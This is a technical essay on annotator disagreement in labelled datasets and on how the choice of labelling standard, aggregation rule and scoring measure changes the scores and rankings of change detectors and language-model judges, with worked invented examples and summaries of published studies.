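If annotator mistakes caused most disagreement, one label should take a clear lead as ratings accumulate. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected nearly 20,000 judgments on whether one statement follows from another. They found that disagreement very often persisted as they added ratings and varied the amount of context. Plank (2022) reports in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that at least 20% of this data shows plausible variation.

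Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, built a larger collection, ChaosNLI. They took 3,113 pairs of statements from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, choosing pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. They asked 100 new people to label each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs.

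Two of the SNLI pairs show that items with the same three-to-two vote can have very different label distributions when more people annotate them. In one, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the second statement is that the person is falling to safety. In the other, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the second statement is that she is listening to music. The original annotators voted three to two for entailment on both. The 100 new annotators split 50–50 between entailment and neutral on the parachute pair, but 93 chose neutral on the headphones pair.

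A unanimous vote doesn't prove agreement either. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports a test that included 12 pairs with five identical votes, to screen out careless annotators. At least ten people labelled each pair, and even for these they gave different labels with legitimate explanations. Twelve pairs are too few to show how common this is.

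Plank calls such differences "human label variation" and distinguishes them from errors such as lapses of attention. She argues that combining the votes into one label hides real ambiguity, and urges researchers to publish every annotator's labels. She points out that most papers proposing ways to learn from disagreement still test their models against majority labels.

Nie and colleagues tested models from 2018 to 2020 and found that they were about 90% accurate on the pairs with the most human agreement and about 50% accurate on those with the least. Most of the errors the models shared were therefore on pairs that people disagreed about. They argue that if a new model gains a few points on those pairs, it might understand the text better, or it might just be better at predicting which label won a close vote.

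### Objections to keeping the distribution

A small panel gives only a rough estimate of how opinion divides on any single edit, and the size of the error is calculated below. Majority labels have the same problem, since they come from the same small panels and a close vote can easily produce the wrong label. Averages over several hundred edits can still show which of two detectors is closer to the annotators, provided the measure suits small panels.

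Another objection is that a distribution counts slips as opinions. Nie and colleagues mixed pairs with a known answer into the work and blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%. The people who remained typically reached about 92%, so about 8 votes in 100 were wrong even when the answer was clear. The seven people who thought the woman was definitely listening to music may have slipped. Builders can remove some slips before calculating the shares, for example by having annotators review one another's reasons, as in *VariErr NLI*. Majority voting removes slips only when the vote isn't close, because one slip can decide the label in a three-to-two vote.

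Distributional labels are useful even when the final decision is yes or no, such as whether a bank sends an edit to a compliance officer, because each bank can choose its own cut-off. A cautious bank could send every edit that at least 20% of annotators consider material, and a busier one could set the cut-off at 60%. A builder who stored only majority labels can't offer that choice.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that some questions have a correct answer, however people vote. Suppose the bank has voice recognition, and half the annotators call the passive edit cosmetic because they didn't think of voice recognition. Under two-way conformance they are wrong, and a detector shouldn't gain points for predicting their oversight. Nie and colleagues recommend distributions especially for tasks that study how people use and understand language, which covers edits labelled by their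 effect on ordinary readers. For edits labelled by their effect on obligations, a builder should first try to settle the disagreement with a better rule, more context or an expert, and keep the distribution only where more than one reasonable reading remains.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Suppose annotators grade one edit on a four-point severity scale, and two detectors each estimate how the grades will divide:

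| | No change | Slight | Substantial | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Detector A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Detector B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the formulas below, *p* is the share of annotators who chose a grade and *q* is the share the detector gave it. Each sum runs over the four grades.

- cross-entropy = −Σ *p* ln *q*
- Brier score = Σ (*q* − *v*)², averaged over annotators, where *v* is 1 for the grade that an annotator chose and 0 for the others
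- Manhattan distance = Σ |*p* − *q*|
- Wasserstein distance = Σ |*P* − *Q*|, where *P* and *Q* are the shares at or below each grade

Lower is better for all four. The last column gives the score of a detector that reproduces the annotators' shares exactly.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.41 | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| Brier score | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
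| Manhattan distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

The Manhattan distance is 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6 for A and 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 + 0 = 0.6 for B, so the detectors tie. The distance doesn't depend on the order of the grades, so predicting "severe" for an edit that an annotator graded "no change" is penalized no more than predicting "slight". It therefore suits labels without an order, such as entailment, contradiction and neutral. With only two labels, it is twice the absolute error in the predicted share of annotators who called the edit material.

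The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, takes the order of the grades into account. It measures how much probability has to move, multiplied by how many grades it has to cross. The annotators' cumulative shares, from the lowest grade to the highest, are 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 1. Detector B's are 0.2, 0.8, 1 and 1, so correcting B means moving 0.3 down by one grade, a distance of 0.3. Detector A's are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, which differ from the annotators' by 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, a total distance of 0.8. A does much worse because it predicted that a fifth of annotators would consider the edit severe when none did.

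The calculation treats every step on the scale as equally large. If the bank acts on anything graded "slight" or above, the step from "no change" to "slight" matters more than the others, and the builder can give it a larger penalty.

The Brier score squares each error, so it penalises B's two errors of 0.3 more than A's one error of 0.3 and two smaller errors. Like the Manhattan distance, it ignores the order of the grades. It is a reasonable choice for two unordered labels, especially when a builder wants a score that one badly wrong prediction can't dominate.

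Cross-entropy, by contrast, depends on the probability that a detector gave to the grades people chose, and it becomes infinite if any of those grades had zero probability. If one annotator out of 20 had graded this edit "severe", B's score would have gone from 1.28 to infinity because B gave that grade zero probability. This is useful if the detector should never rule out a view that somebody holds, but with unreliable annotators a single mistaken grade could make the average for the whole test infinite. Researchers usually prevent this by setting a small minimum for *q*, but the ranking of detectors can then depend on the minimum they choose.

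Averaged over many panels, a detector gets its best cross-entropy or Brier score by predicting the true shares in the population, even when each panel is small. This isn't true of the Manhattan distance. Suppose 30% of all possible annotators would call an edit material, and five of them judge it. A detector that predicts 30% has an expected Manhattan distance of 0.346, while one that predicts 20% has 0.334. The less accurate prediction does slightly better because the most common result from a panel of five is one vote for "material", or 20%. The effect disappears as panels grow, but with three to five annotators a builder should report cross-entropy or the Brier score alongside any distance.

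Rank correlation is the measure to use when a detector gives one number per edit, such as an embedding similarity, rather than a distribution. The builder ranks the edits by the annotators' average grade and again by the detector's score, then calculates how well the two rankings match. The detector's scale doesn't affect the result, so embedding similarity can be compared fairly with edit distance. But an edit that everyone grades "slight" has the same average as one that divides people equally between "no change" and "substantial", so a detector that distinguishes them scores no higher. Rank correlation also doesn't show where to set a cut-off.

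### Noise in small panels

If half of all possible annotators would call an edit material, the share who do so in a panel of *n* has a standard error of √(0.25/*n*). The right-hand column of the table shows the average Manhattan distance from the panel's observed split for a perfect detector, one that always predicts the true 50–50 split.

| Annotators per edit | Standard error of the share | Perfect detector's average distance |
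|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

A popular compromise is to use a single label whenever agreement is high enough, but this is unreliable with only five annotators. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) applies an 80% threshold to 450 pairs from ChaosNLI. That is sensible with 100 votes per pair, because an evenly split population would almost never produce 80 votes for one label. With five votes, four to one is enough to meet the threshold, so 37.5% of edits that divide the population evenly would get a single label by chance.

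A larger panel reduces this noise but, as with majority labels, it can't correct for annotators who are stricter than the detector's users.

Builders with a fixed budget must also choose between labeling more edits and collecting more votes per edit. For comparing detectors overall, many edits with a few votes each are usually better, because errors on individual edits largely cancel out in the average. Finding out whether a particular edit is ambiguous requires a large panel. One solution is to collect five votes on every edit and 50 or more on a random subset.

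### The best score a perfect detector could reach

If each edit gets five votes and each vote is equally likely to be "material" or "cosmetic", even a perfect detector would average a Manhattan distance of 0.38, so a score of 0.40 would be close to the best possible. Without an estimate of that limit, nobody can tell how much a detector could improve.

The most direct way to estimate the limit is to have a second panel label some of the same edits and score that panel's shares as if a detector had produced them. This slightly underestimates how well a detector could do, because both panels are noisy. If the score uses squared differences, the panels are the same size, and the annotators vote independently, the correction is to halve the result, because a perfect detector's average squared distance from one panel is half the average squared distance between the two panels.

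If a second panel is too expensive, the builder can simulate one by treating each edit's observed shares as the true ones, drawing many artificial panels of the original size from them, and scoring the observed shares against each draw. With small panels, this tends to make the limit look easier to reach than it is. If five out of five people chose "material", every simulated panel will also be unanimous, though a sixth person might well have disagreed. The simulation therefore works best with shares from a larger panel.

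Nie and colleagues recruited a second panel of 100 new annotators for 200 random pairs from each part of ChaosNLI. The table gives results for the MNLI part, and the models' figures cover all 1,599 pairs. The last column is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares each of two distributions with their average.

| | Matches the majority of 5 | Matches the majority of 100 | Distance from the 100 votes |
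|---|---|---|---|
| Second panel of 100 people | 66% | 86% | 0.07 |
| RoBERTa-large | 67% | 64% | 0.31 |
| BERT-base | 60% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Equal shares for every label | – | – | 0.30 |

RoBERTa-large appears to have matched human performance when scored against the old majority labels, but those labels were so noisy that the collective judgment of 100 people matched them only two times in three. Scored against the better labels, the second panel is 22 points higher than the model. The pairs were chosen because people disagreed about them, so the gap on ordinary pairs would be smaller.

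In the last column, neither model's probabilities were closer to the human shares than assigning one third to each label would be, either. Larger models were usually more accurate than smaller ones but not consistently closer to the human distribution. These models are old and were not trained to predict how people would divide. Researchers still use ChaosNLI to test newer models, as in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

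### The graded paraphrases in LeWiDi-2025

LeWiDi ("Learning with Disagreements") is a series of competitions in which teams build systems to predict disagreement. For the 2025 edition, Leonardelli and colleagues provided four datasets, and 15 teams submitted predictions. The dataset closest to a divergence detector's task is the set of Quora question pairs described earlier, which four annotators graded from −5 to 5.

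Teams could predict either the distribution of grades for each pair or each annotator's grade. Earlier editions scored distributions with cross-entropy. Leonardelli and colleagues replaced cross-entropy, citing research that found it gave counterintuitive results, and used the Wasserstein distance for graded labels. They scored predictions of individual grades by the average error as a share of the scale's range. The table shows the three best systems on the paraphrases and the two baselines.

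| System | Wasserstein distance | Error on individual grades |
|---|---|---|
| twinhter | 0.98 | 8% |
| DeMeVa | 1.12 | 13% |
| Opt-ICL | 1.20 | 12% |
| Most frequent answer in the training data | 3.23 | 36% |
| Random answer | 3.35 | 37% |

A distance of 0.98 means the predicted grades were off by about one point on the 11-point scale. Annotators graded the pair about aliens −3, −1, 4 and 5. A system that predicted a single grade for this pair could not have achieved a distance below 3.25, because any grade is far from at least two of the annotators' grades.

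The leading system, twinhter, is built on BERT, a small model by current standards. It turns each annotator's judgment of each pair into a separate training example, so it learns how a particular person grades. DeMeVa's best entry used GPT-4o (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). For each annotator, the team put ten of that person's earlier grades in the prompt and had the model predict the next one, then combined the four predictions into a distribution. Including the annotators' written explanations in the examples lowered the distance from 1.25 to 1.12.

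The ranking of the top three is uncertain because the test contained only 50 pairs. Leonardelli and colleagues ran a significance test on the distributions and ranked all three as tied for first. The gap between these systems and the baselines is too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear what the systems learned, because the same four people graded the training and test pairs, and they had strong habits. Ignatev and colleagues noticed that one annotator gave 0 to most pairs without a contradiction, even irrelevant ones, where the others used negative grades. The models learned such habits and never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it, so some of the improvement over the baselines comes from knowing the annotators. A detector that checks changes to a contract has to predict how readers whose labels it wasn't trained on will disagree, and Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge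 that the competition didn't test this.

Four votes on an 11-point scale also give a very rough distribution. For every pair, at least seven of the 11 grades get a share of zero, although some other annotator would probably have chosen one of them. A builder who wants graded labels for edits would do better with four or five clearly defined grades and more annotators.

### When one annotator would accept several labels

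So far each annotator has chosen one label per edit. But a single careful annotator might find both "material" and "cosmetic" reasonable for the "share" edit, because the rule doesn't say whether confirming a guess counts as sharing. If the form allows only one answer, the annotator has to pick one, and the data don't show that both seemed reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this situation rating indeterminacy. They compare forced choice, where each person picks one label, with response sets, where each person picks every label they consider reasonable. Which method is used can reverse a decision. Suppose 40% of annotators choose "material" for the "share" edit and 60% choose "cosmetic", but three in ten of those who chose "cosmetic" would also have accepted "material". Then 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 58%, of annotators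 accept "material". A bank that flags any edit most annotators accept as material should flag this one, but would miss it if it relied on the forced choices.

Forced choice also distorts the comparison between people and a language-model judge. Suppose Ben and the judge would both accept either label for some edits, but when forced to choose, Ben picks "cosmetic" and the judge picks "material". Their labels will differ on all of these edits, even though both would accept either one. Another judge that is worse at assessing the edits but breaks ties as Ben does could get a higher agreement score.

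Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including entailment and the factual consistency of summaries. They used different agreement measures to pick the best judge, then checked how well each chosen judge decided which outputs to filter out and estimated how common a property such as toxicity is. In the worst case, judges picked by the usual forced-choice measures performed 31% worse than judges picked with response sets.

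An important limitation of the experiment is that the existing datasets recorded only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate which other labels people would have accepted. They varied the share of people rejecting a label in a forced choice who would also have accepted it in a response set. The range came from their measurements of language models, which had answered in both formats. When this share was low, forced-choice measures that use the whole distribution did nearly as well as response sets. The gap widened once the share reached about 20–30%. Nobody knows the real share for edits, but an inexpensive pilot could measure it.

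The best remedy is to write a rule that leaves fewer ties, or to add an explicit option such as "either". Failing that, annotators can tick every label they consider reasonable, and the builder can score a detector against the share of annotators who ticked each label. These shares can add up to more than 1, so the builder should compare them with the detector's output label by label, for example by averaging the squared differences. For a dataset that already has forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both forced choices and tick-all answers on about 100 items was enough to estimate which labels annotators would tick on the rest. This worked almost as well as having tick-all answers for every item.

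### Getting a distribution from a detector that gives one answer

Many detectors return only "material" or "cosmetic". A builder can treat such an answer as a distribution with all the probability on one label, but this penalizes the detector heavily when annotators are closely split. If three out of five annotators call an edit material and the detector says "material", its Manhattan distance from the annotators' distribution is 0.8 even though it agrees with the majority.

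A fairer method uses a separate set of labelled edits to convert the detector's answers into probabilities. Suppose 70% of the votes there were for "material" on edits the detector flagged, and 10% on edits it let pass. The builder then treats each flag in the test as a prediction that 70% of votes will be for "material", and each pass as a prediction of 10%. On the three-to-two edit, the distance falls to 0.2. If a detector returns a similarity score, the builder can divide the scores into several bands and do the same for each band. For a fair comparison, the builder should convert every detector's output, even if it is already a probability.

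The conversion doesn't help a detector distinguish a divisive edit from a clear one when it gives both the same answer. A language-model judge offers several ways to attempt that:

- read the probability that the model assigned to each label
- put the same question to the model many times and count the answers
- have the model estimate how 100 annotators would vote
- predict each annotator's label separately and pool the predictions, as the best LeWiDi systems did

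The first two measure the model's own uncertainty, which isn't the same as human disagreement. A detector that predicted readers' judgments perfectly could be certain that they would split 60–40, while a weak detector might be uncertain about a technical term on which every engineer agrees. Repeated answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to the text. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measures how often language-model judges contradict themselves across several kinds of task. Getting the same answer 100 times shows only that the model is consistent.

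The evidence suggests that a model's confidence is a poor guide to how much annotators agree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski concluded that the uncertainty in 2019 models didn't reflect the uncertainty found among people. Ignatev and colleagues found something similar in newer models, which often predicted that annotators would be unanimous on items that looked simple but had divided them. In one such item, a person recalls when a single rupee was a day's salary, and another replies, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators thought the reply was ironic.

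This also affects how a builder should check a detector's confidence. The usual calibration test checks whether a detector that is 90% confident agrees with the majority label 90% of the time. Plank warns that this test fails when people disagree. If 60% of readers would call an edit material, a detector that reports 60% is correct. But a large panel's majority label will almost always be "material", so across many such edits the detector will look badly underconfident. The builder should instead compare the detector's 60% with the share of readers who voted "material".

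## How a detector's accuracy depends on the labelling standard

To score a detector on yes/no decisions, such as whether a bank sends an edit to a compliance officer, someone has to turn the annotators' votes into yes/no labels. How they convert the votes can change which of two detectors scores higher.

### Two detectors and 100 invented edits

Suppose five annotators have each judged 100 edits, and two detectors, A and B, have flagged some of those edits. The figures are invented.

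| Votes for "material" | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | 10 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 50 | 100 |
| Flags from A | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 33 |
| Flags from B | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The next table scores both detectors under three standards.

| Votes that make an edit material | Material edits | A: precision | A: recall | A: F1 | B: precision | B: recall | B: F1 |
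|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or more | 50 | 94% | 62% | 0.75 | 100% | 32% | 0.48 |
| Three or more (majority) | 24 | 67% | 92% | 0.77 | 94% | 63% | 0.75 |
| All five (unanimity) | 10 | 30% | 100% | 0.47 | 56% | 90% | 0.69 |

When an edit counts as material only if a majority of annotators vote that it is, detectors A and B perform almost equally well. If one vote is enough, another 26 edits count as material. Detector A had flagged nine of them, so nine of its false alarms become correct flags, and the gain in precision nearly makes up for its 17 new misses. Detector B had flagged only one, so its recall falls by half.

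If an edit counts as material only when all annotators agree that it is, 14 edits that were material by majority become cosmetic. Detector A flagged 12 of them, and these flags are now false alarms. Detector B flagged six, so its precision falls too, but the other eight no longer count as misses. This reverses the detectors' ranking, although their answers haven't changed.

Much of this reversal comes from how readily each detector flags edits. F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the number of flagged edits plus the number of material edits, so a detector tends to do best when it flags about as many edits as are material under the standard. A flags 33 edits and gets its highest F1, 0.81, at a cut-off of two votes, which makes 34 edits material. B flags 16 and also peaks at 0.81, but at four votes, which makes 16 edits material. If the detectors return scores rather than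 yes/no answers, a builder can use a separate set of edits to set each detector's flagging threshold for the chosen standard before comparing them.

A single changed vote could also reverse A's lead under majority labels. If one annotator switched to "cosmetic" on an edit that had three votes for "material", and that A flagged and B let pass, A's F1 would fall to 0.75 and B's would rise to 0.77. *STABLEVAL* (2026) argues more generally that rankings based on majority labels can change with the choice of annotators when a label depends on one vote and the systems' scores are close. In the invented set, 18 edits split three to two. If the builder had hired only three of the five annotators, each of those edits would have had a 30% chance of getting the opposite label, so about five labels would have changed on average.

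### Leaving out the disputed edits

Some builders keep only the edits on which every labeller agreed. In the invented set of 100 edits, this removes 40. Of the remaining 60, detector A gets 58 right (97%) and detector B gets 59 right (98%). With majority labels on all 100 edits, their accuracy is 87% and 90%.

The scores rise because the detectors made most of their errors on the edits the builder removed. On the 40 disputed edits, A matches the majority on 73% and B on 78%, while calling them all cosmetic would score 65%. The bank can't leave those edits out when it uses the detector, so 97% and 98% are poor estimates of the accuracy it would get. The gap between the two detectors also shrinks to a single edit.

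A milder policy, used to build PAWS, drops only the three-to-two splits. It also moves B ahead of A, with F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.84, mainly because six of B's nine misses were edits with exactly three votes.

### Rescoring real systems

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) rescored nine fact verifiers, which are models that judge whether a document supports a statement. They gathered 1,749 examples from 14 published tests and had four language models judge each one. People then rechecked the 344 examples where at least one model had contradicted the original label and its explanation had passed three further model-based checks. These reviewers concluded that 117 labels were wrong and 159 examples were ambiguous. In one ambiguous example, the document supports the statement only if the reader knows that the Red Devils are Manchester United.

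The table shows the six verifiers that scored highest on the original labels. The measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements, multiplied by 100. The middle column uses the corrected labels and leaves out the ambiguous examples.

| Verifier | Original labels | Corrected labels | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
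| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (R1-distilled) | 70.8 | 82.9 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (R1-distilled) | 69.7 | 81.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | 7.5 |

Every score rose, as in the invented example. But MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth, level with a general-purpose model it had led by 4.5 points.

Seo and colleagues conclude that bad and ambiguous labels can distort rankings, which seems right, but the new labels aren't neutral either. On the ambiguous examples, o1 scored 9, where guessing would score about 50, so it contradicted nearly all of the original labels. Seo and colleagues suggest that this happened because the 14 tests treat ambiguous cases differently, but the way the examples were selected is probably a bigger cause. An example could reach this group only if a strong language model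 had already contradicted its label. Other language models would tend to contradict the same labels, while MiniCheck did so less often. Wrong original labels also stayed in the set if all four models made the same mistake. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but models that resemble them still have an advantage.

The share of examples labelled unsupported also fell, from half to 44%, so the second standard may have been more lenient as well as more accurate. Because Seo and colleagues corrected labels and removed examples at the same time, their results don't show how much each step contributed.

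Other rankings have stayed the same when the labelling standard changed. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts compared the same pairs of answers from six language models. In 2,885 comparisons, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Even in these comparisons, the two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of the pairs and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. Yet the ranking of the six models was the same under either group's labels.

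Jha then calculated how likely the switch from experts to crowd workers was to change the ranking. The switch moved each model's win rate by about 2 points, so two models less than 4.3 points apart had at least a 5% chance of trading places. One pair was only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping, but didn't. The chance that at least one model would move was 28% with six models, and would be 86% with ten models spread over the same range.

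The rule for combining votes also mattered, because the two experts disagreed on half of the comparisons and a tie-breaking rule therefore decided many of the labels. Across five ways of handling ties, the share of pairs with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. Four of the five did not change the model ranking, and the fifth changed the positions of four of the six models.

*DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents ask before acting when they should. Its three annotators labelled 156 scenarios, agreeing unanimously on 79 and splitting two to one on 70. The ranking of ten models on these 149 scenarios was close to their ranking on the unanimous ones alone (correlation 0.96), partly because the 149 include the unanimous ones. The same three models also led under each annotator's labels. The leaders might well differ if the annotators agreed less, as did those who marked the Swiss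 government pages for Wastl and colleagues.

Rankings of divergence detectors are probably less stable than rankings of models based on human preferences. A stricter standard for what counts as a material change lowers the base rate, which reduces precision most for detectors that flag many edits. When people choose the better of two answers, neither answer belongs to a rare class, and a stricter annotator doesn't systematically favour one model.

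### When an average hides a changed conclusion

The cut-off matters just as much when annotators give scores instead of votes. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had an AI system revise the presentation of research papers while leaving the science alone. To check that the science was unchanged, three people compared 30 pairs of versions without knowing which was the original. They scored five aspects of each pair from 0 (materially different) to 2 (preserved). The researchers divided each total by the maximum of 10, averaged the three results, and called a pair preserved if the average was at least 0.8.

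| Aspect | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Experimental set-up | 1.93 |
| Method | 1.87 |
| Core contribution | 1.63 |
| Results | 1.60 |
| Conclusions and main claims | 0.97 |

The average over all pairs was 0.80, the same as the cut-off, and 20 of the 30 pairs passed. Many scores were probably close to the cut-off, so moving it slightly could have changed that count considerably.

The formula also lets high scores on four aspects outweigh a failure on the fifth. If all three people consider the conclusions materially different and everything else preserved, the pair scores 8 out of 10 and passes. Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores for conclusions to changes in framing and say that the core scientific content survived. But the conclusions are what many readers take away from a paper, and the preprint study by Brierley and colleagues would have counted a change to a main conclusion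 as meaningful.

If a pair counted as preserved only when all three people gave full marks on every aspect, at most 14 pairs could have passed, because the average score for the conclusions was 0.97. The three people agreed fairly well on the published labels (Fleiss' kappa of 0.62), so the difference between 20 and at most 14 comes from the rule for combining scores rather than from careless annotation.

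### The standard inside a language-model judge

A language-model judge applies a standard even if nobody has chosen one. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) had seven models score how similar two passages were in meaning, from 0 to 100. The passages came from Wikipedia and were identical except for one sentence, in which software had inserted "not", swapped "and" with "or", or replaced a name or date. The study measures how these changes affect the scores but doesn't assess whether the scores are correct.

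All seven models gave negations the lowest average score and conjunction swaps the highest, but they used very different parts of the scale. For a single sentence and its negation, the average ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or more, while GPT-4o scored 16% that high. If a builder labelled every pair with a score of 90 or more as cosmetic, GPT-5.6 Sol would miss almost every negation in these passages and GPT-4o would catch most.

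GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed the word "not" and still given a high score. The prompt defined similarity by shared ideas and subject matter, and nearly all of each passage was the same, so a high score was reasonable. But that definition is wrong for a specification in which one "not" can reverse a rule.

Aksoy and colleagues also changed the definition in the prompt, but only for Gemma. Negated passages averaged 81 with the original prompt, which described four bands of scores. The average rose to 91 when they removed the bands and fell to 64 when they used a rubric that reserves its top band for "completely equivalent" texts.

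Even with that stricter rubric, Gemma wasn't strict about every type of edit. It put 75% of the conjunction swaps in the top band, although replacing "and" with "or" in a contract can change what a party owes. A builder who gives a judge the annotators' written rule should therefore still check the judge's answers for each type of edit.

The builder also needs to set a separate cut-off for each combination of model and prompt, using labelled edits outside the test set. Giving the judge two identical texts is another useful check. In one version of the experiment, Gemma extracted facts from each passage and a program compared the two lists. Identical passages scored only 58 on average, because Gemma often extracted different facts from the same text.

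### Choosing a standard from the cost of errors

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call the cut-off "a policy determination" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of their paper on rating indeterminacy. It is sensible to base the cut-off on the consequences of the two kinds of error.

Let *m* be the cost of missing a material change, *f* the cost of a false alarm, and *p* the share of readers who would consider the edit material. Flagging the edit has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *f*, and letting it pass has an expected cost of *p* × *m*. Flagging is cheaper when:

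*p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*)

| Cost of a missed change | Cut-off for *p* | Votes needed out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times that of a false alarm | 10% | 1 |
| The same | 50% | 3 |
| One-ninth of that of a false alarm | 90% | 5 |

For the bank, a false alarm takes a few minutes of a compliance officer's time and a missed change could leak balances, so one annotator's vote should be enough to label a change material. False alarms are much more expensive for a company that writes to a million customers whenever its detector flags a change to the terms, so it might reserve those letters for changes that every annotator considers material.

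The formula treats the share of annotators who call an edit material as the share of readers who would. This is risky under the one-vote standard, where one careless vote can make an edit material. Suppose 65 of the 100 invented edits are plainly cosmetic, and each annotator wrongly calls 5% of them material. About 50 of the 65 would get no material votes and 13 would get exactly one, so most of the 16 one-vote edits could be mistakes. A builder who adopts this standard should have someone recheck those edits first.

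A builder can also choose between two detectors without yes/no labels, by weighing how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If three of five annotators call an edit material, flagging it counts as 0.4 of a false alarm and letting it pass counts as 0.6 of a miss. Over the invented set, these fractions add up to 11.8 false alarms and 5.6 misses for A, and 2.2 false alarms and 13.0 misses for B. A is the better choice if a miss is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The bank should choose A, and the company with a million customers should choose B. This method also avoids counting the harm of misses twice, which happens when a builder adopts a lenient standard because misses are harmful and then gives them extra weight in the score.

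Some users don't act on individual edits. A regulator who only wants to know what share of a company's edits are material can tolerate a detector that flags the wrong edits, provided it flags the right number. By majority, 24 of the invented edits are material. A would flag 33 and B would flag 16, so neither would give the regulator a good estimate.

### Fixing the standard before seeing the scores

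The invented set allows at least seven standards: five cut-offs, dropping every disputed edit, and dropping only the three-to-two splits. Detector A has the higher F1 under three of them and detector B under four. Someone who calculated all seven and published only the most favourable result could make either detector look better without reporting a false number, and readers would have no way of knowing about the other six.

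Choosing a standard after seeing results can mislead even researchers who have no product to promote. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compares ways of combining verdicts from several language-model judges. During the analysis, the researchers noticed that accepting a proof only when all three judges passed it worked especially well, and they predicted that this rule would beat the others on 600 unexamined cases. It scored 0.873, a statistical tie with the other combinations, which scored between 0.868 and 0.878. The rule combined judges' verdicts rather than annotators' labels, but a labelling standard that looks best on one set of edits could similarly lose its advantage on another.

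Jha wrote down decision rules before each run. One rule required him to stop and report the result if the ranking didn't change, rather than add models until one moved. A builder can similarly record the labelling rule, the cut-off and the treatment of disputed edits before running any detector. If the builder later finds a real fault in the standard, they can correct it and publish the scores from before and after the correction. Committing to a standard early doesn't make it good, since Yang and colleagues also set their cut-off of 0.8 in advance.

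### What a report should state

A builder should publish every annotator's labels, as Plank urges, so that readers can apply a standard the builder never considered. Jha examined four datasets for comparing groups of annotators but could use only two. Of the other two, one had only one person's judgment of each conversation, and the other contained combined scores without the individual judgments.

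The report on a detector's accuracy should also give:

- **The rule:** the full guideline, with the unit of text, the context that annotators saw and the default for doubtful edits.
- **The annotators:** how many there were, what they knew about the subject, how they trained, and how often each one chose "material".
- **The aggregation:** how many votes make an edit material, or how the builder combined graded scores, and when the builder decided this.
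- **The disputed edits:** how many there were, whether they stayed in the test, and how the detector did on them alone. For the invented set, this would be 40 edits, with an accuracy of 73% for A and 78% for B by majority.
- **The base rate:** the share of material edits in the set under each standard (50%, 24% and 10% in the invented set) and an estimate of the share in real use.
- **Scores under at least two standards:** precision, recall and F1 under the standard fixed in advance, and under another that some users would reasonably prefer. If the ranking of detectors changes between them, the report should name the uses that each detector suits.
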